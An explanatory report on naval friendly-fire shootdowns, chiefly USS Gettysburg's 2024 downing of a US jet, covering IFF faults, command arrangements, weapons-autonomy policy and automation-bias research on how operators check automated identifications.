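The IFF equipment could appear to be working between faults. This became more dangerous when the watch in the CIC changed while the jets were returning, because the new operators did not know about the malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). If faults occurred at random, once an hour on average, an operator who had been on watch for half an hour would have had a 61% chance of not having seen one. Unless the previous watch passed on the warning, the new one could easily conclude that IFF was working and that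 tracks that did not reply were not friendly. As the earlier example of a broken interrogator showed, a hidden fault makes the lack of a reply seem much stronger evidence of this than it is.

Nobody reported the five failures up the chain of command, so the strike group's staff did not know about them either. Shukla treats this as a breach of the group's standing orders, in which its commander expected all US units to have "fully operable IFF systems". The Navy's definition of an equipment casualty may have contributed, because it covers faults that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a restart does not clearly qualify, even if it returns an hour later.

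A test query to the ship's own helicopter, which was nearby, could have revealed the problem. But with an intermittent fault, a successful test would not have shown that the next reply would get through.

Shukla writes that Gettysburg deployed with known problems in IFF, CEC and Link 16. Business Insider reports that, early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the ship's core system for working with other units, including in identification and tracking. The people responsible for the ship therefore knew of a general problem, but the operators on watch did not know that it affected the readings in front of them.

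### Five minutes without a cease-fire

The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander can act without asking permission unless a superior intervenes. When Gettysburg announced that it was engaging, silence from the carrier therefore meant the cruiser could go ahead.

At 23:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but by then it was too late to prevent the first shot. Almost five minutes passed after the first report of the engagement before the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the admiral, ordered the ship to hold or cease fire.

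An order after one minute would have been too late for the second jet, because Gettysburg fired at it about 40 seconds after firing at the first. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigation nevertheless found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That standard is demanding if the first sign of trouble was the lawyer's observation at 23:25, but less so if the carrier's staff should have recognised the target when Gettysburg announced the engagement. The long delay endangered the third jet more. At 300 knots, an aircraft flies 25 nautical miles in five minutes.

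The blue tracks show that at least one display in the group had the correct identity or soon received it. Much like the crew of USS Sides in 1988, the carrier's crew had information the cruiser needed but did not get it across in time. Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to provide "forceful backup", meaning they did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

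Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force with a clear picture and working equipment, and that the known IFF and link faults called for tighter control. This is persuasive for aircraft returning to the carrier, which controlled their movements, but less so for missiles, because a ship that must ask permission for each shot may lose the time it needs to defend itself. The group could have required permission only for shots at unknown tracks in the area where its aircraft were landing, although an enemy missile could also have approached through that area.

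### Little practice together

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was with the group on 23% of the days when the carrier's aircraft flew.

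They had also trained together less than planned before the deployment. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast cut a ten-day exercise to two days. An official in the strike group told investigators that this left no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

A cruiser crew that had often watched Truman recover its aircraft would have known what a returning tanker looked like on radar and which aircraft normally landed last. It might also have discovered, before combat began, how its IFF faults affected the way those aircraft appeared, although practice would not have repaired the IFF software.

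### Was the captain to blame?

The investigation found that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that he had low situational awareness, that his combat information center team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him.

These findings are compatible because the Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him, including information he had not taken in. The Vincennes investigators were more lenient. They concluded that the ship's captain had acted prudently on the information he had, some of which was wrong. By that standard, a captain whose team told him that two missiles were approaching would have a stronger defence. But the Gettysburg investigators also found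 that their ship's captain could have understood and mitigated the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency, so they held him partly responsible for how little he knew.

Captain Justin Hodges left Gettysburg in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not state whether the Navy fired him for cause. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved". This could include removing someone's qualification to stand watch until they requalified. The Navy withheld the names and individual penalties.

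Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. He thought a more accurate assessment would have made people question what they saw and back each other up more effectively.

### A fault across the fleet

A Navy officer told TWZ that the software fault affecting how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", not confined to Gettysburg, and that the Navy had worked with its contractors to correct it. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. The money covered Aegis deficiencies in general, so the cost of the IFF correction alone is unknown.

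The Pentagon's 2011 trials of Mode 5 had already found faults in the same connections with Aegis and CEC. The Navy has not disclosed whether the 2024 faults had the same cause.

More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and every one with the faulty software could have misread a friendly aircraft. Most of them did not shoot one down, but this is only weak evidence that their crews were better, because such a mistake requires that a missing reply, a suspicious flight path and a crew expecting an attack happen to coincide. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, but it has not published figures showing how much either the software changes or the training has reduced the risk.

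### Other friendly-fire cases

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at a US MQ-9 Reaper drone during the same campaign against the Houthis. Business Insider reports that the missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. The malfunction explains the miss, but not why the crew had taken the drone for an enemy.

Kuwaiti air defences, not warships, shot down three F-15Es on 2 March 2026. All six crew survived, according to *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026). New Lines Magazine's *Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* asks whether the air-defence crew or their software failed to recognise the jets' IFF, but there is still no public answer.

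A US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes U.S. Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. A US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, reports that the military has not identified the other aircraft or explained the error, so it could have been a Navy aircraft, even though no ship was involved.

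The Gettysburg, Kuwait and Hormuz incidents all happened during or soon after drone or missile attacks. This fits the earlier finding that gunners who have just been attacked are more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. However, forces seldom fire at aircraft unless they expect an attack, so the timing alone does not show that stress caused these mistakes.

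## How are operators kept in the loop, and do they catch mistakes?

People approved most of the mistaken shots described so far. A Patriot crew agreed to fire at the RAF Tornado in 2003, the captain of Vincennes turned the firing key, and the captain of Gettysburg decided to engage two friendly jets. In each case someone had the power to stop the shot but wrongly believed the target was hostile.

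### Four ways to share the decision

Commanders can divide a decision to fire between people and software in roughly four ways.

| Arrangement | What the system does | How a person stops the shot | Time to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Labels the track and suggests a response | By not ordering it | As long as the target's approach allows |
| Action on consent | Prepares the engagement and waits for approval | By withholding approval | As long as the target's approach allows |
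| Action unless vetoed | Announces the engagement and fires after a delay | By intervening | The length of the delay |
| Automatic within set limits | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | By switching the mode off or narrowing the conditions, usually in advance | Possibly none once a track qualifies |

If an operator is distracted, a system that needs consent holds fire, which endangers the ship, while a system that fires unless vetoed shoots, which endangers friendly aircraft. A veto also works only if the person who holds it hears about the engagement in time. Gettysburg's superiors could veto its shots, but the ship fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first.

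Much of the time that automation saves comes from preparing the shot, and a crew can automate that step while still approving each launch. In the earlier example from the designers of the carriers' self-defence system, a supersonic missile arrives 20 seconds after it appears, and a manual decision takes 15 seconds. Suppose that it and the interceptor both fly at about one kilometre per second. A crew that takes 15 seconds to decide intercepts the missile 2.5 kilometres from the ship. If the software prepares everything and an operator takes 5 seconds to approve the launch, the intercept happens at 7.5 kilometres. A fully automatic system that takes one second intercepts the missile at 9.5 kilometres.

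In a raid, waiting for an operator's approval uses up much more of the time available to respond. If one operator approves engaging four such missiles in turn, at 5 seconds each, the last approval comes as the missile hits.

An aircraft at 300 knots takes more than two minutes to cover the same 20 kilometres. The radar measures a track's speed before anyone has identified it, so a commander could reserve automatic fire for the fastest tracks and require consent for the rest. This would protect a jet on its landing approach, but not one returning at high speed.

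### Approving a shot and checking an identity

An operator who approves a shot may be deciding only a narrow question, such as whether the rules permit firing at a hostile track, without checking whether the track is hostile. Checking requires evidence that could show the track's label to be wrong. Approval takes a second or two, but getting that evidence may require another IFF query, a call to another ship or a look at the track's history.

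In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target during an exercise. The ship's officers meant to fire at the target, but they approved the shot without establishing which object the automatic gun would hit, and the gun tracked the aircraft. Its two crew members ejected safely.

### What the rules require

US policy on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for weapons designed so that the people who decide whether to fire can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It also calls for rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions, and for training and procedures specific to each system.

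The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the directive's 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator can intervene to stop an engagement, the weapon is "operator-supervised". A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security, a law and policy journal, complains that people routinely conflate these terms. The categories are harder to apply on ships because an operator can move a combat system from one to another by changing its mode.

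New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that engage equipment to defend a crewed ship against sudden or saturating attacks. An automatic defence against missiles fits this exemption well. The exemption also depends on classification, since the system will treat a jet as a missile if it mistakes it for one.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never defines an "appropriate level" of judgment or says who decides it. A flexible standard makes sense when one commander may face a lone aircraft and another a mass of missiles. But with such a standard, it is hard to show that a crew with five seconds to approve a shot had too little control.

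According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new edition of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the new edition by early December. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. That could bring much more of a warship's combat system under review, although software that only advises on a track's identity might still be exempt.

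Congress may add its own requirements. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that would keep lethal force under human authority. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported a Senate panel's approval in July, but that approval alone does not make the rules law.

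Britain's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can consist of setting a system's limits in advance, so an automatic air-defence mode can comply. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off. Neither policy specifies how much time or evidence an operator needs to check an identity.

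International talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rule. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November and gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

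By 3:30 in the morning on the last night of the conference, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" in the text, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

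The International Committee of the Red Cross called for "meaningful human control" in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The effect on navies will depend largely on how autonomous weapons are defined. UN guidance describes them as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which would include many ships' automatic defences. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

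### Patriot crews and trust

The inquiries into the Patriot losses of 2003 found that crews were trained to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado reported that the Army also taught them to react quickly and engage early. Their training covered generic threats, with little on the threats in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew that fired at the Tornado therefore did roughly what it had practised.

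A Defense Science Board panel reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that IFF had performed poorly and that the batteries lacked a good shared air picture. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the war. Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the batteries in Iraq faced few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

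The battery that killed the F/A-18 pilot on 2 April shows how uncertain that control can be. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers brought to "ready" in case the battery had to engage the apparent ballistic missile. The commander had not yet decided to fire, but the system was in its automatic firing mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

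John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the losses, argued in a 2017 paper for CNAS that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. He concluded that having a person in that role does not guarantee effective control, particularly if training covers only routine operation.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts Patriot with Aegis, whose crews keep more of the control, and treats the difference as evidence that an organisation's training and doctrine affect how far people defer to machines. About a month after the paper came out, the Aegis ship Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets. Greater human control evidently did not prevent that mistake, but one shootdown is too little evidence about error rates to refute the comparison.

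### What the Navy studied after Vincennes

The Office of Naval Research responded to the Vincennes shootdown with a long programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers put experienced officers through simulated encounters near a coast, with a mix of harmless and threatening tracks, and recorded their decisions and errors. The laboratory had six stations that imitated the consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center.

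The programme also studied how officers made decisions in practice. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) analysed 14 incidents. In 87% of their judgements about what was happening, the officers matched the features of the situation to a pattern they knew. In another 12%, they built a story that explained the evidence. They rarely compared options side by side.

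Pattern matching is fast and works well when the pattern is right. But a climbing airliner and an approaching fighter share several features, and an officer who has identified a track as an attacker may explain away the features that do not fit.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that ships' systems of the time served even experienced decision makers poorly. The team built a prototype around the two kinds of reasoning. One of its displays plotted a track's height against its range over time, so that a climb or descent appeared as a line. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and the assumptions each explanation needed.

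Eight pairs of experienced officers tried the prototype in simulated scenarios, with one officer in each pair acting as captain and the other as tactical action officer. With it, they were more aware of the important tracks and spent less time asking each other for basic data. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and the developers ran the test. The prototype also relied on the data being matched to the right aircraft. A height plot would probably have shown the Vincennes crew that the airliner was climbing, but if the software had attached the data to the wrong track, the plot would have been convincing but wrong.

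*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a later plan to test the displays and the training together, which would show whether a crew needs both.

The programme's name reflects the official emphasis on stress, which Dotterway disputed. He thought the more important failure aboard Vincennes was a lack of negative feedback, the engineering term for a signal that corrects an error before it grows. No routine step required anyone to compare the reports that the aircraft was descending with its recorded height. On this view, a calm crew could have made the same mistake, and better feedback might have helped a stressed crew correct it.

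### What happens when the aid is wrong

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether students in a simplified flight simulator caught the mistakes of an automated aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The students who had the aid were told that it was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, they caught it 59% of the time, while students working without an aid caught 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

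The participants had correct evidence and often did not use it, which weakens the claim that operators fail only because their information is faulty. The experiment also shows that people can detect such events very well without automated help.

Operators also miss more automation failures when they have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had people steer and manage fuel while an automated system watched the engines. Participants detected only 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it alternated between good and poor. People who only monitored the engines caught most failures. An officer who is also fighting gunboats or talking to headquarters is much less able to check a label than one whose only job is to check it.

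A very reliable aid gives people little practice at catching its mistakes. If a system mislabels one track in 1,000, an operator who has seen 200 of its labels has an 82% chance of never having seen an error:

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen participants match weapons to targets using aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. Some aids organised the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. At 80% reliability, an aid's errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision. This suggests that software should show operators the evidence before recommending a conclusion. At 60% reliability, however, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

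Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) ran the experiment closest to IFF, reported in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, using an aid that classified each soldier as "friend" or "unknown". The "unknown" classification was 67% reliable in some trials and 80% in others, and only half the participants knew these figures.

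If an "unknown" is an enemy 67% of the time, the odds are 2 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, so a rational shooter should treat the two cases differently. Participants who knew the figures adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work them out from experience. On a ship, though, the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy changes with the traffic and the condition of the interrogator, so a fixed figure in a manual could mislead.

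Advice can also overturn a judgement that someone has already made. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images of targets and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in most cases.

Such reversals can reduce accuracy. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and reverses 60% of the judgements that random advice contradicts. That person ends up right on only 46% of the contradicted judgements (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), which is worse than tossing a coin.

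Reliance on AI varies unevenly with experience. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this over-reliance levelled off as knowledge increased. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew trust AI more without making them better at spotting errors.

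Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and none risked killing a colleague or losing a ship. Naval officers have more training and stronger reasons to be careful, but they are also busier and have less time. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of error rates on a warship, but the direction of the effect is probably the same, since similar experiments have found automation bias in professional airline pilots.

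### Is human judgement the essential safeguard?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that a person must make the decision to use lethal force. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions but should not have made the decision, because software calculates from patterns and cannot judge intent or context.

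The incident also suggests that human judgement has limits. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same wrong conclusion. With no evidence against it, Ramos had little basis for doubting it.

Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean and in structured airspace, which are less cluttered than a city street. This applies more to missile defence far from land than to the Gulf, where the crew of the Vincennes was watching an airway, an airfield shared by fighters and airliners, and a gun battle.

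The best evidence for human judgement at sea may come from the British destroyer HMS Gloucester in 1991. An officer watching the radar became convinced that a contact was an Iraqi missile, although it looked much like the American A-6s that had been returning along the same route. The ship shot it down, and it was a missile. The psychologist Gary Klein suggests in *Sources of Power* (1998) that the officer had noticed, without being able to explain it, that the contact first appeared farther from the coast than an A-6 would. An experienced officer had used information that was not in any of the ship's rules. But a crew that fires at a friendly aircraft can feel just as certain, so the officer's confidence alone would not have justified the shot.

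The opposing argument is that people are becoming the weak point in identification. The Defense Science Board wrote in 1996 that the burden of merging the evidence "is becoming excessive" and called for automated procedures. It also pointed out that the rules that minimize friendly-fire casualties do not minimize total casualties. By the same logic, an operator who vetoes too many shots can cause more deaths than the vetoes prevent.

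A small calculation shows when a check is worth having. Suppose the system recommends firing at $F$ harmless tracks and $T$ attackers. An operator vetoes a share $c$ of the wrong shots and a share $v$ of the right ones. If $L_{hit}$ is the loss from hitting a harmless aircraft and $L_{miss}$ the loss from sparing an attacker, the check helps only if

$$\frac{L_{hit}}{L_{miss}} > \frac{vT}{cF}$$

The table applies this to 100 recommended shots and assumes the operator wrongly vetoes 5% of the good ones. The 35% comes from Skitka and colleagues, whose participants resisted about that share of wrong recommendations. The 90% represents an operator with better evidence and the time to use it.

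| Wrong recommendations | Share the operator catches | Harmless aircraft saved | Attackers spared | Break-even $L_{hit}/L_{miss}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.35 | 4.95 | 14 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 4.95 | 5.5 |

For a commander who thinks hitting a friend is twice as bad as sparing an attacker, even a mediocre operator check is worthwhile when one recommendation in ten is wrong. When only one in 100 is wrong, neither operator's check is worthwhile, because both operators veto more good shots than bad ones.

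In these figures, every veto is final. If the ship has three layers of defence, as in the earlier example, giving up the first raises an attacker's chance of getting through by only 3.2 percentage points. The break-even ratio in the third row then falls from 14 to about 0.45, and the mediocre check becomes worthwhile. Human checks are therefore most valuable while the target is still far away. In the last seconds, a person who sees only the system's own picture does little to protect friendly forces and may endanger the ship.

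People without an aid caught nearly everything in the flight simulator, but people did badly when they were busy and when a machine had already given them an answer. People can catch mistakes, then, but the experiments do not support treating a person's presence as a safeguard in itself.

### Giving the operator something to check

A label such as "hostile" gives an operator no way to check it. A display could add that the aircraft failed three IFF queries, the last of them 8 seconds ago, and that its height comes from one radar. Showing the time of each reading would help with the kind of fault aboard Gettysburg, where old IFF replies stayed on the screen. The list has to be short, because an operator with 15 seconds to check twenty readings will probably go back to trusting the label.

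McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots use a decision aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

The equivalent on a ship would be a warning, shown beside each affected track, that the interrogator had just restarted. A separate maintenance panel is less useful because the person deciding about the track may never see it. The warning can only be as good as the software's ability to detect its own faults, and a confidence figure that does not account for a hidden fault could do more harm than no figure.

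TADMUS researchers also taught officers to question their first explanation. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a method in which the instructor asks officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball shows their assessment is wrong, and to explain how that could be. Officers who had the training noticed more of the evidence that conflicted with their assessment.

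Software could show operators the most plausible innocent explanation for a suspect track, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. This prompt should appear early. Operators have time to consider it when an aircraft is two minutes away, but hardly any when a supersonic missile is approaching. If the prompt appears for every track, operators will soon learn to dismiss it.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid missed and to follow its wrong advice. If two operators each accept 65% of wrong recommendations independently, both will accept the same wrong recommendation about 42% of the time. If the same display persuades them both, that figure stays near 65%.

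A useful second check therefore needs different evidence or a different task. Someone on another ship with a separate radar can provide different evidence. Someone in the same room can do a different task if their only job is to look for signs that a track is friendly, and if they form a view before hearing the label. Judging first is not enough on its own, since the participants in Holbrook's experiment did this and still deferred to a robot. The second person also needs the authority to delay a shot, and the crew needs to have practised using that authority.

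Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*). Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the aid's bad advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag).

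Warship crews should practise with an interrogator that drops replies, a data link that fails and a track number that changes, without being warned in advance. Instructors should include simulated attacks in the same exercises and count both how often a crew fires on friendly aircraft and how often it fails to stop an attack. If they score only the first, they may train the crew to hesitate when a missile is coming.
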